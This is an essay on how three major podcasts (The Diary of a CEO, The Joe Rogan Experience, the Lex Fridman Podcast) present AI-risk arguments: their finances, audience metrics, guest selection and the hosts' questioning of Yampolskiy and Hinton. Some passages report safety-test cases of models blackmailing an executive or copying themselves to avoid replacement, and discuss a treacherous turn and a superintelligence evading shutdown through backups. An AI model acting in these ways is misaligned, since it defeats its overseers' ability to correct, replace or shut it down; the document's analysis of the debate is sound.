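# The Diary of a CEO, The Joe Rogan Experience and the Lex Fridman Podcast as venues for AI-risk arguments

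## The three programmes, their hosts and their audiences

The Diary of a CEO, The Joe Rogan Experience and the Lex Fridman Podcast are interview programmes in which a host talks, usually to one guest, for anywhere from an hour to most of a working day. Each comes out as video on YouTube and as an audio podcast. Steven Bartlett, who hosts The Diary of a CEO, is a British entrepreneur and investor. Joe Rogan is an American comedian and fight commentator, and Lex Fridman is an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their guests include presidents, athletes, comedians and physicists, as well as people who build artificial intelligence, people who think it may kill everyone and people who think that fear is misplaced. As a result, an argument about AI risk that once circulated mostly among specialists now reaches audiences in the millions.

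The argument has its own vocabulary. *AI risk* is the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers most people, as distinct from lesser harms such as job loss or fraud. The discussion often concerns *superintelligence*, meaning an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. *Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. A speaker's *p(doom)* is that speaker's personal estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. (Speakers differ on what counts as catastrophe and over what period, so two guests who both answer "20 per cent" may not agree about very much.)

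The *doom view* is that catastrophe from advanced AI is likely, or likely enough to justify stopping or sharply slowing its development. A *risk sceptic* expects AI to become powerful but thinks catastrophe is unlikely or manageable. A *capability sceptic* doubts that AI is, or soon will be, as capable or valuable as its makers say. An executive who expects AI to cure most diseases and a professor who thinks the whole industry is a bubble may both reject the doom view, but they disagree with each other about as much as either disagrees with it. A host who has interviewed a dozen such executives has therefore still not covered the professor's case.

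### The Diary of a CEO

Bartlett released the first episode of The Diary of a CEO on 29 September 2017. In the first five episodes he talked alone about being an entrepreneur, as if reading from a diary. In the sixth he interviewed Mark Stringer, the head of a web and design agency, and interviews have been the usual format since. They run from one hour to two or more. The show had 799 episodes by mid-February 2026.

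Steven Bartlett, the host of *The Diary of a CEO*, co-founded Social Chain, a social media marketing company in Manchester, in 2014 and left it in 2020. Since 2021 he has been an investor on the BBC's *Dragons' Den*, a television programme on which entrepreneurs pitch for money. His business interests include an investment fund for start-ups.

Bartlett has kept control of the programme. Since 2024 its network has been Flight Studio, a company he co-founded and chairs. His media businesses belong to a holding company, Steven.com, and he still owned more than 90% of it after outside investors bought in during October 2025. The programme's income comes largely from sponsors. In August 2021 he put his own income from it at $1.2 million a year. That figure must now be far out of date, since he has reportedly turned down an offer worth an estimated $100 million from a streaming platform.

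In 2022 the Advertising Standards Authority, Britain's advertising regulator, ruled that Bartlett had promoted Huel, a meal-replacement brand, on the podcast without making clear that the segment was an advertisement. In 2024 it banned advertisements for Huel and the nutrition company Zoe that featured him without properly disclosing his relationship with the two firms. No comparable body regulates the interviews. The accuracy and impartiality standards of Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, do not cover podcasts.

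### The Joe Rogan Experience

Rogan's programme is eight years older, having begun in 2009. A typical episode lasts two and a half to three hours. He came to it from stand-up comedy and martial arts. He told Fridman in 2020 that between the ages of 15 and 22, "all I did was fight".

The Joe Rogan Experience has depended financially on Spotify, the streaming service, since 2020. That year Spotify signed Rogan to an exclusive three-and-a-half-year deal, reportedly worth over $200 million (Jones, 2024, *Exclusive podcasts have lost their allure for Spotify chief Daniel Ek*). A second deal in 2024 let him publish on Apple, Amazon and YouTube as well. According to Reuters' *Spotify renews multiyear deal with podcaster Joe Rogan* (2026), that contract carried an estimated "earnout" of $250 million, and the renewal Spotify announced on 8 October 2026 has similar terms. Both details come from anonymous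 sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. An earnout ordinarily depends on results, so the $250 million is better read as an estimate of what Rogan could receive than as a sum Spotify had paid.

These contracts are licences, under which Spotify pays to carry the programme but does not own it. *Spotify renews Joe Rogan on multi-year license, price undisclosed* (Rijo, 2026) lists what Spotify left out of its announcement of the latest contract, including the price, the end date, and how the two parties sell and share the advertising. *Spotify and Joe Rogan strike new deal with reported $250M earnout* (The News International, 2026) reports that Spotify will continue to sell the advertisements, which is plausible but not stated in Spotify's own post.

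### The Lex Fridman Podcast

Fridman is the only one of the three hosts trained as a researcher in the field. He took a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Drexel University in 2014, with a dissertation on recognising people from how they use their computers and phones. He joined MIT the following year and still holds a research post there. The fullest account of his career is *The Idiot* (2025), a rather critical profile in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The title is Dostoyevsky's, and Fridman applies it to himself.

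Fridman started the podcast in April 2018, interviewing scientists and academics, often for two or three hours. Some episodes now last about nine hours. The audience was in the thousands until 2019, when Fridman was lead author of a disputed MIT study of Tesla's Autopilot, which claimed that people driving a semi-automated car do not become distracted. The study caught the attention of Elon Musk, who invited him to Tesla's headquarters. The resulting interview, only the eighteenth episode, raised the viewership into the millions and, according to CJR, gave Fridman access to Silicon Valley. Technology industry leaders have been regular guests ever since.

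YouTube, which shares revenue with successful channels, pays Fridman but would not tell CJR how much. He also has sponsors, whose products he praises in long, often philosophical monologues at the start of an episode. Patreon, where fans pay creators directly, is a minor source of income, with 416 paying supporters in late 2025.

Fridman listened to Rogan long before he became a broadcaster himself. In September 2020, shortly after appearing on The Joe Rogan Experience, he had Rogan on his own programme. Introducing that episode, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Joe Rogan* (2020), he called Rogan an inspiration and said he had been a fan for over a decade. He praised him for being "genuinely curious about wild ideas", with artificial intelligence among his examples. Later he told Rogan that he had been naturally jealous of other people in his early twenties, and that Rogan was the main person who taught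 him to "truly celebrate the success of others". In these passages, Fridman describes learning from Rogan to be open-minded and generous towards guests. Those are attractive qualities in a host, but it is less clear whether they suit an interview with someone who is building a technology that other guests call lethal.

### The size of the audiences

Rogan had more than 21 million followers on YouTube and more than 18 million on Spotify in October 2026, according to Reuters. Fridman had close to five million YouTube subscribers in December 2025. Two figures for The Diary of a CEO were in circulation in late 2026, 12.1 million and 19.1 million. The lower one is probably out of date. Press reports in June 2025 said the programme was gaining 300,000 to 500,000 subscribers a month, and at that rate it would take about 14 to 23 months to grow from 12.1 million to 19.1 million. About 19 million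 is therefore the better figure for the second half of 2026.

*Spotify Wrapped 2026 Results Revealed* (Stern, 2026) lists the top ten podcasts worldwide and in the United States from the ranking Spotify publishes every December. The Joe Rogan Experience came first on both lists, for the seventh year running worldwide. The Diary of a CEO came second worldwide and sixth in the United States. The Lex Fridman Podcast was on neither list.

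Bennett (2026), in *Comedy surges in Spotify Wrapped*, reports that in Britain, however, Bartlett overtook Rogan in Spotify's figures for 2025 and stayed first in 2026, with Rogan second. Four programmes that rank below The Diary of a CEO worldwide rank above it in the United States: Theo Von's, *Crime Junkie*, Shawn Ryan's and Amy Poehler's. A larger share of Bartlett's Spotify listeners than of theirs must therefore live outside the United States. At least on Spotify, an argument about AI is thus more likely to reach British listeners through Bartlett's programme than through Rogan's.

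Chart positions do not show listeners' age, sex or politics, and the available evidence on these points for Fridman is impressionistic. CJR places him in a "dude-pod-sphere" of male hosts who promote one another to an audience of very online men. This may well be right, but it is a journalist's characterisation rather than a count. The profile also cites a University of Southern California study which found that podcast hosts are mostly male and 77% white, but that finding does not cover listeners. Fridman professes no political orientation. He has complained that whenever he talks about politics "half the audience is pissed off at me", which suggests that his audience is politically mixed, or at least that he believes it is.

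### What the counts measure

These numbers all measure different things. Following or subscribing to a programme is free, and someone who has done so may not have listened since. CJR says that Rogan has more subscribers than the New York Times and Fridman more than the Washington Post. If CJR is counting the newspapers' paying readers, the comparison strongly favours the podcasters.

A download means that a file has arrived on a device. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the trade body that writes the industry's measurement standard, noted in its 2017 edition that the device usually does not, or cannot, report whether anyone played the file. IAB (2017) was concerned with advertisers, but the same problem arises in measuring how many people heard an argument. Under the bureau's rules, a download is valid once the device has received enough of the episode to play for one minute, and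 each user counts once in 24 hours.

Plays and views come closer to listening, but every platform has its own definition. Podnews' *Spotify redefines a "play"* (2026) sets them side by side:

| Platform | What it counts | Minimum | Repeat counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify, since June 2026 | Play | 30 seconds | Once per user per session |
| Apple Podcasts | Play | Anything above zero | No limit of one per user |
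| YouTube | View | Not published; generally believed to be 30 seconds | Not published |

The choice of threshold can change audience figures substantially. Podnews reports that its own weekly programme had 2,093 downloads to Apple Podcasts in May 2026 but 3,200 Apple "plays". When American radio lowered its minimum from five minutes of listening to three, the measured audience rose by 23%, though nobody was necessarily listening for longer. Comparisons over time on a single platform are also unreliable. Spotify has shown play counts since May 2025 but did not explain how it calculates them until June 2026. According to Spotify's *Introducing a New Standard for Podcast Plays and Upgraded Creator Analytics Experience* (2026), it chose thirty seconds because that length filters out accidental starts. That seems reasonable, but a thirty-second play is weak evidence that anyone followed an argument.

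A chart rank doesn't show how far first place is ahead of second, and it depends on who is counting. Two days before Spotify ranked Rogan first again, Apple ranked him third in the United States, down from first in 2025. *Joe Rogan Dethroned as Apple Podcasts Reveals Most Popular Podcasts of 2026* (Stern, 2026) reports that *Crime Junkie* and the New York Times's *The Daily* were ahead of him. Edison Research, an audience research firm, ranked him first in the country for the second quarter of 2026, but it ranks by reach, the share of weekly podcast listeners aged 13 and over who hear a programme at all. These results don't contradict each other, because the people who use Apple's app are not the same as those who use Spotify's, and neither group is the whole country.

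A view count does not show how much of an interview people watched. Suppose a three-hour interview about AI risk has ten million views on YouTube, and that a view is counted after thirty seconds. If everybody left at that point, they watched about 83,000 hours in total, and hardly anyone heard more than the opening trailer. If everybody stayed to the end, they watched 30 million hours, 360 times as much. The actual total would be somewhere in between. The programme's staff can estimate it from the viewing data YouTube gives to channel owners, but the public cannot.

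Publicity for podcasts often combines audio and video figures, which can count the same person several times. For example, a woman's phone downloads an interview overnight, which counts as one download. She plays it in Apple's app on the bus and pauses twice, which makes three plays if Apple counts every press of the play button, as Podnews suspects. She then watches ten minutes on YouTube at lunch and finishes the interview on Spotify in the evening, which adds one view and one play. The combined figure is six for a single listener. Adding the three programmes' figures together would make the overcount worse because they share listeners. Fridman himself listened to Rogan's programme for more than ten years.

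## Who is invited: guests who warn, reassure or doubt

Most of the people Bartlett has interviewed about AI came to warn about it. Most of Fridman's AI guests build it, and Rogan's are split between people who fear it and people who fund or sell it. This summary is based on the table below, which covers January 2023 to early December 2026 and includes an episode only if AI was the main subject and the guest came to talk about it.

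The rule excludes a lot of material, especially from Rogan. Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan's Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* notes that he returns to the subject with guests ranging from academics to UFC fighters. In Shortform's episode summaries, *The Joe Rogan Experience*, AI comes up in six of the 21 episodes released between 12 May and 17 June 2026. Only one of the six guests, the investor Marc Andreessen, works in the industry; the others include two comedians, a singer and an astronomer. In September 2026 Rogan told the physicist Carlo Rovelli of his "crazy hope" that people would hand government over to AI, perhaps including decisions about war. According to Scribner (2026), in *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars*, he also conceded that AI taking over the world was horrifying. Of these episodes, the table includes only Andreessen's. It also omits Elon Musk's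 appearances on Rogan's show, which cover many subjects.

The table groups guests by the view they argued on air, except for heads of AI companies, who have their own row. It lists only a selection of guests, and Rogan alone had published more than 2,500 episodes by November 2026, so percentages calculated from it would be meaningless.

| | The Diary of a CEO | The Joe Rogan Experience | Lex Fridman Podcast |
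|---|---|---|---|
| Doom view | Geoffrey Hinton, June 2025; Roman Yampolskiy, September 2025; Tristan Harris, November 2025; Stuart Russell, December 2025; Yoshua Bengio, December 2025; Daniel Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, December 2023; Jeremie and Edouard Harris, May 2024 and April 2025; Yampolskiy, July 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, March 2023; Max Tegmark, April 2023; Yampolskiy, June 2024 |
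| Risk sceptic | None | Marc Andreessen, July 2023, November 2024 and May 2026 | Andreessen, June 2023; Yann LeCun, March 2024 |
| Capability sceptic | Scott Galloway, May 2026; Ed Zitron, August 2026 | None | None (but see LeCun, below) |
| Head of an AI company | Mustafa Suleyman, September 2023; Amjad Masad, on a panel, May 2025 | Sam Altman, October 2023; Jensen Huang, December 2025 | Altman, March 2023 and March 2024; Dario Amodei, November 2024; Sundar Pichai, June 2025; Demis Hassabis, July 2025; Huang, March 2026 |
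| None of these | Mo Gawdat, June 2023, August 2025 and June 2026 | None | Sebastian Raschka and Nathan Lambert, January 2026; Peter Steinberger, February 2026; David Heinemeier Hansson, August 2026 |

Most of Bartlett's guests who hold the doom view are eminent. Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun for their work on neural networks, and Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, founded the Center for Humane Technology. Bartlett's two doubters appeared in 2026. Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, came on the show to argue that the AI "job apocalypse" is marketing hype (The Diary Of A CEO, *Scott Galloway*, 2026). Gawdat, a former Google executive, is hard to classify because he expects people to do great harm with AI for a decade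 or so before AI makes life much better. Nobody in Bartlett's column came mainly to argue that superintelligence is coming and will probably turn out fine.

Fridman's column has no doom-view guest in the selection after June 2024, when he interviewed Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. In 2023 he had interviewed Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for a pause. Summify's *Lex Fridman* lists the 24 videos on the channel from mid-October 2025 to 10 November 2026. Six are plainly about AI: a review of the field, an episode on a popular AI agent, one on programming, one on mathematics, and two with Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on. Raschka writes in *State of AI 2026 with Sebastian Raschka, Nathan Lambert, and Lex Fridman* that the review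 lasted four and a half hours and went from the geopolitics of the AI race to how developers train language models. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's March interview with Huang, the chapter on when human-level AI will arrive lasts a little over two minutes, and the chapter on video games lasts nearly seven.

Brumfiel (2026) reported for American public radio, in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, that fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging in mid-September 2026. Fridman's next AI video covered a visit to Taiwan with Huang.

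The row for company heads groups guests by job, and their views on AI risk differ. Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Huang of NVIDIA told Rogan that an AI doomsday was never going to happen (TweakTown, *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan an 'AI doomsday is never going to happen'*).

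### How guests come to be chosen

None of the three programmes seems to have published a rule for choosing guests. Rogan has long said that he picks people he wants to talk to. Bartlett, in the opening minutes of *AI Expert* (2025), The Diary of a CEO's episode with Tristan Harris, promises listeners to "deliver the guests that you want me to speak to". A host who follows his own curiosity may neglect a whole side of an argument because it bores him, while following demand will bring in more of whatever the audience already clicks on.

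Several guests appeared soon after they or their organisations had released or published something. This is ordinary publicity, and it favours people with new work over people who only disagree with that work. Fridman published his interview with Altman eleven days after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. His interview with Yudkowsky followed on 30 March, the day after *Time* ran Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development. Tegmark's came three weeks after his institute's open letter asking for a six-month pause. Andreessen published an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World* early that June and appeared on Fridman's programme about two weeks later. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, went on Bartlett's programme the week his book came out.

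Connections also affect who is invited. As noted above, Musk helped open Silicon Valley to Fridman. Yampolskiy appeared on all three programmes within about fifteen months, which suggests, but does not prove, that producers watch one another's guests. Andreessen's venture capital firm reposted his May 2026 conversation with Rogan on its own outlet, under both men's names.

Some people are absent from these shows because they declined to appear. Altman turned down The Diary of a CEO, according to the notes published with a transcript of the Harris episode, although he had already talked to Rogan once and to Fridman twice. Bartlett can't fairly be blamed for that, but when Harris told the audience that AI companies say one thing in public and another in private, Altman, the executive he was largely talking about, was not there to dispute it.

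### Zitron's case against the industry

Ed Zitron is a British writer and podcaster who also runs a public relations firm. He had argued that AI is a bubble well before Bartlett invited him, for instance in a debate for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank (Bateman and Zitron, 2025). Shortform's *The Man Who Calls BS On AI* (2026) summarizes the case he made to Bartlett.

Zitron's central charge is that the AI industry's money goes round in a circle. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend the money on computing from the same three companies. Those companies then report it as AI revenue. He puts the large companies' total AI revenue at barely over $100 billion, 70% of it from OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with more than $1 trillion committed to data centres and chips. By his figures, OpenAI lost $20.9 billion in 2025 and expects to need $100 billion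 a year. Subscriptions add to the losses because a customer can use $400 worth of computing on a $20 plan and as much as $14,000 worth on a $200 plan.

From this he predicts a crash in which OpenAI runs out of money by 2027, chip orders collapse, and so does Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia makes up 7–8% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so ordinary pension savings would also lose value. He expects the leading technology shares to fall by 50–70%.

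Events since August have partly supported this account. Zitron thought Anthropic would reach the stock market before OpenAI, and it did, on 19 November. But investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion on the first day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so the money he expects to dry up was still available.

Zitron could be right about all of it without refuting the argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous. That argument is that if someone builds one before anybody has solved alignment, it may pursue aims its makers never intended, without anyone being able to stop it. This doesn't depend on whether OpenAI makes a profit. Finance affects when such a system might arrive and who would build it, and a crash could delay it by several years. But the published research and the existing models would remain, and governments could keep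 funding the work. Zitron himself draws a comparison with the dot-com crash, and the internet arrived despite that crash, in which he says 90% of the companies failed. He replies that the cables laid in the 1990s stayed useful, whereas idle AI chips would have little second use, but that is a reason to expect a longer delay.

According to The Diary of a CEO's description of *The Man Who Calls BS On AI* (2026), Zitron explains why superintelligence is "a myth sold by tech billionaires". If that were true, it would answer the argument that AI is dangerous. But the claim depends on what the machines can do, and his case is weaker there than on finances. In Shortform's summary, he calls language models advanced pattern matchers, good for producing and summarising text and for help with code. Less than six weeks after the episode, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central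 open problem in theoretical computer science, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

The episode spends little time on danger from AI systems themselves. Going by the chapter list, the two chapters on hacking and blackmail take up less than eleven minutes of nearly two and a half hours. The blackmail chapter bears directly on a claim Harris made to Bartlett in November 2025, that an AI model will blackmail an executive to stay running if it learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive is having an affair. Zitron answered that stories like this come from deliberate prompts in controlled tests. He is right, but most of what is known about how models behave in an emergency also comes from such tests. The test shows that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. Bartlett's audience heard the two accounts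 nine months apart, and Harris and Zitron never met on the programme.

### What a risk sceptic argues instead

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Fridman interviewed him in March 2024, directly disputes the argument that AI is dangerous. He is sceptical of what language models can do because he thinks they lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He does expect machines built with other methods to surpass people eventually, but he still thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

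He told Fridman that superintelligence will arrive gradually rather than as a single event. Engineers will build systems about as clever as a cat, then cleverer ones, and will add guardrails as they go, much as they made jet engines reliable over decades. He also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In his account, that wish evolved in social species such as chimpanzees and is missing in orangutans, which live mostly alone, so a machine would have it only if someone put it there. If one system did go wrong, he said, other AI systems could help to contain it.

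The usual reply, which Russell has put to LeCun in print, is that a machine needs no wish for power, because staying switched on and acquiring resources will help it achieve almost any goal (an idea called *instrumental convergence*). LeCun answers that designers can build limits into the goals. The dispute is then about whether designers will get to learn from their mistakes. They can fix a jet engine that fails on a test stand, but people with the doom view think that the first serious failure of a superintelligence may leave nobody able to fix anything.

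Andreessen argues more bluntly that a machine is not alive, so it does not want things, and that it is a category error to expect it to turn on its makers. He also complains that people who believe in doom cannot say what evidence would prove them wrong, which is a fair criticism of some of them. His point about wanting is weaker, since a chess program wants nothing and still beats nearly everyone who plays it.

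Andreessen does not doubt the technology. On Rogan's programme in May 2026, he said that AI models now surpass human experts in fields like medicine and law, according to Shortform's *#2501* (2026). He expects the long-term effect to be overwhelmingly positive, according to his firm's page, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026). Zitron would agree with almost none of this, so a programme that answers Yampolskiy with Zitron gives its audience a rebuttal that is incompatible with Andreessen's.

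### What a balanced guest list would look like

The simplest standard of balance is an equal number of guests on each side. Fridman's episodes from 2023 and 2024 come close, with three guests for the doom view and two risk sceptics, plus company heads. Rogan's column also comes close if each of Andreessen's visits is counted separately, but Bartlett's does not.

But a host who wants equal numbers from each side must first decide what the sides are. If they are "doom" and "not doom", Zitron and Andreessen are on the same side. If there are three sides, the host needs two guests who reject doom for every one who predicts it. Equal numbers can also make a fringe look like half the field. The standard example is news coverage of climate change. In *Balance as Bias*, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) found that just over half of the articles they sampled from leading American newspapers gave roughly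 equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, long after most scientists had attributed it to human causes.

That suggests matching the guest list to expert opinion. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. On that basis, four or five AI guests in ten should be people who put the risk at 10% or more. A programme that never invited anyone to argue this view would leave out a large part of the profession.

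Inviting guests in proportion to expert opinion is also difficult. The survey measured probabilities, which don't sort researchers into camps. The median answer to one of the questions was 5%, and a researcher who gives that answer might want to halt development or might think the risk well worth taking. The answers also date from late 2023, before AI systems were proving famous conjectures. It is also unclear whose opinion should count. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea on which LeCun and Russell disagree. The least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas. A supporter of the doom view will conclude that the sceptics have not studied the arguments, but a sceptic can answer that people seldom study an idea they find silly, and that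 those who do study it were already worried by it.

Neither standard takes account of what a guest has at stake. Both risk sceptics in the table had a direct interest in the industry, LeCun as a Meta employee and Andreessen as an investor, and Huang, who agrees with them, sells the chips. Guests who warn have books and organisations to promote, but less money is at stake. Some sceptics have no such interest. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, was the guest on *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), a podcast episode from late November about whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. LeCun addresses the same question, but nobody in Bartlett's column came to argue for his answer.

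## How the hosts question their guests

Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence, made his case on all three programmes. Fridman published his interview on 2 June 2024, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *#431* (2024). Shortform's *#2345* (2025) dates Rogan's to 3 July 2025, and Bartlett's, The Diary Of CEO's *Roman Yampolskiy* (2025), followed on 4 September. Rogan told Yampolskiy that he had invited him because the conversation with Fridman had frightened him, so the interviews are not independent. But Yampolskiy gave Fridman and Rogan much the same argument, with the same references to squirrels and a stolen credit card, so most of the difference between those two conversations comes from the hosts.

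### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy's argument starts with how companies make AI. Programmers used to write a system's rules by hand. Now they set up a neural network, feed it data and computing power, and find out afterwards what it can do, a process he compares to watering an alien plant. He says capability grows with computing power much faster than safety improves with funding. He concludes that the systems will go on improving until they far surpass people, while safety research falls further behind.

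People could not predict what such a system would do. Someone who plays a strong chess program can predict that it will win, but not which moves it will make. People also could not control the system, just as a group of squirrels could not work out how to control humans.

Testing is not enough, because a test can catch a system lying but cannot show that it never will. A system may behave well while it is weak or watched, then behave differently once it has more power, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a *treacherous turn*. Mathematical proof works for small programs that stay the same, but Yampolskiy says nobody knows how to apply it to software that keeps rewriting itself and acts in the physical world. The software that checks the proof also needs checking.

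In Speak AI's *#2345*, a machine transcript of the Rogan interview, Yampolskiy argues that even a very reliable system will eventually make a mistake. He imagines one that makes a billion decisions a minute and gets one in a billion wrong. It would make about one mistake a minute, and its chance of getting through ten minutes without any would be about 1 in 22,000. If it were a million times more reliable, the first mistake would still come after about two years on average. Humanity can't be replaced like a stolen credit card, so safety would have to be perfect forever, which Yampolskiy thinks is as impossible as perpetual motion. He concludes that people should not build general superintelligence and should get most of the benefits from narrow systems, such as those that predict protein shapes.

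Yampolskiy's arithmetic is correct, but it isn't enough to prove his point, because it assumes that every mistake is fatal and that the rate of fatal mistakes never falls much. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% in the first century and halved in every century after that, the total would never exceed 2%, however long people kept the system running. He would presumably answer that the danger grows as the systems do. He may be right, but that is a forecast about engineering, not a proof that safety is impossible. Even if nobody can prove that a system is safe, it doesn't follow that the system will kill anyone.

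### What Fridman and Rogan tested

Fridman challenged nearly every part of this argument. Rogan accepted most of it and sometimes got there before his guest.

| Yampolskiy's claim | Fridman | Rogan |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can predict what the next system will be able to do | Progress is gradual, so there will be warnings | Agreed |
| A superintelligence would escape human control | People would take decades to trust it with power grids and governments | Agreed, but suggested it might be kind, or leave people alone |
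| Tests cannot prove it safe | Asked whether engineers could build in self-doubt | Said that if he were an AI he would hide his abilities |
| One failure could be final | An unintended result is a long way from killing billions | Agreed |
| People should not build it | Companies would not want a product they could not control | China will build it anyway |

Fridman's most persistent objection was that progress is gradual. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he said he was struggling with the idea that a controllable model could be followed by an uncontrollable one, with no warning sign in the first. Yampolskiy replied that a model might become superintelligent two months into a nine-month training run, long before anyone tested it. Fridman did not believe that a system which helps people write emails could turn into one that destroys civilisation in a single step.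 Yampolskiy eventually said he could accept a disagreement that was only about whether it would take years or decades. Fridman then pointed out that decades would give people time to develop the safety tools. This exchange is the most useful part of the interview because it shows how much of the disagreement depends on speed.

He also complained that AI had not yet done any serious damage, which left safety researchers unsure what they were defending against. Yampolskiy answered that small accidents work like vaccines. If an AI killed twelve people, everyone else would notice that they were still alive and carry on. He may be right about how people would behave, but his view is hard to test because it fits both a lack of disasters, which would mean the danger is still ahead, and small disasters, from which people would draw the wrong lesson.

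Some of Fridman's objections are now out of date. In June 2024 he said that AI companies were building tools with no real agency, and that much of their talk about superintelligence was marketing. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Fridman also asked Yampolskiy to argue Yann LeCun's side, that open research is the best protection and that people control what they build. Yampolskiy said he couldn't make a case that LeCun was right, so Fridman made part of it himself. He argued that if developers publish their models early, many people can study how they fail while the failures still do little harm.

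Fridman did not press Yampolskiy on how often an AI system's failures would be catastrophic, though the whole argument depends on it. Four minutes in, Fridman distinguished between getting a system to do something its makers didn't intend and getting it to destroy civilisation. Yampolskiy said the damage would be in proportion to the system's capability, which addresses how bad the worst failure could be but not how often failures would be that bad. Fridman then asked how the killing might happen.

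Rogan opened by saying that people with money in AI tell him it will be good for humanity, and that he finds people like Yampolskiy more believable. He mentioned that Marc Andreessen and others call the warnings fear-mongering and think we'll be fine, but he gave none of their reasons, so Yampolskiy had no argument to answer. Rogan's own objections were better. He suggested that an AI would have no cause to harm people who had lost all their power and were no threat to it. Yampolskiy replied that builders destroy an ant colony because they want the land, not because they hate ants. Rogan also hoped that a machine without ego or greed would be kinder than people are. Yampolskiy thought that any AI that expected rivals would still have reason to gather resources and prevent those rivals from being created.

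Rogan let many factual claims go unchallenged. Yampolskiy told him that machine-learning experts, when surveyed, put the chance of doom at 30%. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median answer to one of the questions about extinction was 5%. Rogan himself said that an earlier ChatGPT model had uploaded itself to other servers when it learned that a new version would replace it. He was probably thinking of safety tests in which researchers gave models the chance to copy themselves inside a staged environment. Yampolskiy did not correct him, and said that people had predicted such things decades ago.

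### Bartlett's interviews with Yampolskiy and Hinton

Bartlett raised an objection with Yampolskiy that many listeners will have thought of first, that people could simply pull the plug. Yampolskiy called this silly. He said that nobody can switch off a computer virus or the Bitcoin network, and that a superintelligence would have made backups and foreseen the attempt. His reply is fair for a system that has already spread across many machines, but it doesn't show that people would fail to stop one earlier, while it still ran in a single company's data centre.

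Much of the interview was about work. The Diary Of A CEO's description begins with a warning that AI could end humanity, followed immediately by the claim that it will take 99% of jobs. These predictions are separate, because AI could take nearly every job without physically harming anyone, and a system could be lethal before most employers used it. A viewer who came for career advice would also have heard the case that AI could cause extinction.

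Bartlett's method is clearer in his June 2025 conversation with Geoffrey Hinton, The Diary of a CEO's *Godfather of AI*. He asks for Hinton's biggest concerns and offers to write them all down. When Hinton distinguishes people misusing AI from AI deciding that it doesn't need people, Bartlett asks, "Is that a real risk?" The naive-sounding question makes Hinton say what he knows and what he doesn't. Bartlett also asks how Hinton, of all people, could have failed to foresee the danger. Hinton answers that the neural networks of 20 or 30 years ago were so primitive that worrying about their outsmarting people seemed silly.

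Bartlett's main objection was that people also thought their days were numbered when the atomic bomb arrived, and "we're still here". Hinton agreed, but said that the bomb was good for only one thing, whereas AI is good for many, so nobody is going to stop developing it. His answer explains why AI would be harder to restrain, but not whether humanity survived the bomb through good sense or luck. Bartlett didn't pursue that question and moved on to European regulation.

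### Making a guest defend his number

Fridman said in his introduction that Yampolskiy puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.99%, with many more nines, while engineers who build AI usually say between 1% and 20%. He first asked Yampolskiy for the probability. Yampolskiy asked over what period, and Fridman proposed a hundred years. Yampolskiy then described the perpetual safety machine. He never gave a figure for the century, and Fridman did not ask again.

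Rogan put Yampolskiy's p(doom) to him as "99.9". Yampolskiy said it was another way of saying that people cannot control superintelligence indefinitely, and Rogan then asked when he had started working on the subject. Near the end, Yampolskiy explained that the tiny remainder was the chance that his proofs were wrong. His p(doom) therefore expresses his confidence in an argument and has no date attached. It isn't directly comparable with the engineers' figures, which answer a different question, though Fridman invites listeners to compare them in his introduction.

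Hinton was more forthcoming with Bartlett. He said that LeCun, who was confident that people would stay in control, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was confident that everyone would die, were both too extreme. When Bartlett asked which of them he would bet on, Hinton said he often gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out. He called this just "gut", based on the thought that people are still the ones making these systems and are quite ingenious. He gave little derivation for the number, but the audience can see from his explanation how lightly to hold it.

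### How the time goes

Fridman and Rogan each talked to Yampolskiy for about two and a quarter hours, and Bartlett's episode lasts an hour and a half. Fridman kept to the dangers of AI, including the loss of work and meaning, for most of the first hour and three quarters. The chapter on whether the universe is a simulation lasts seven minutes, some of them about whether researchers could safely test a dangerous AI inside a simulated world. Much of the rest of the episode is about aliens, consciousness and the meaning of life.

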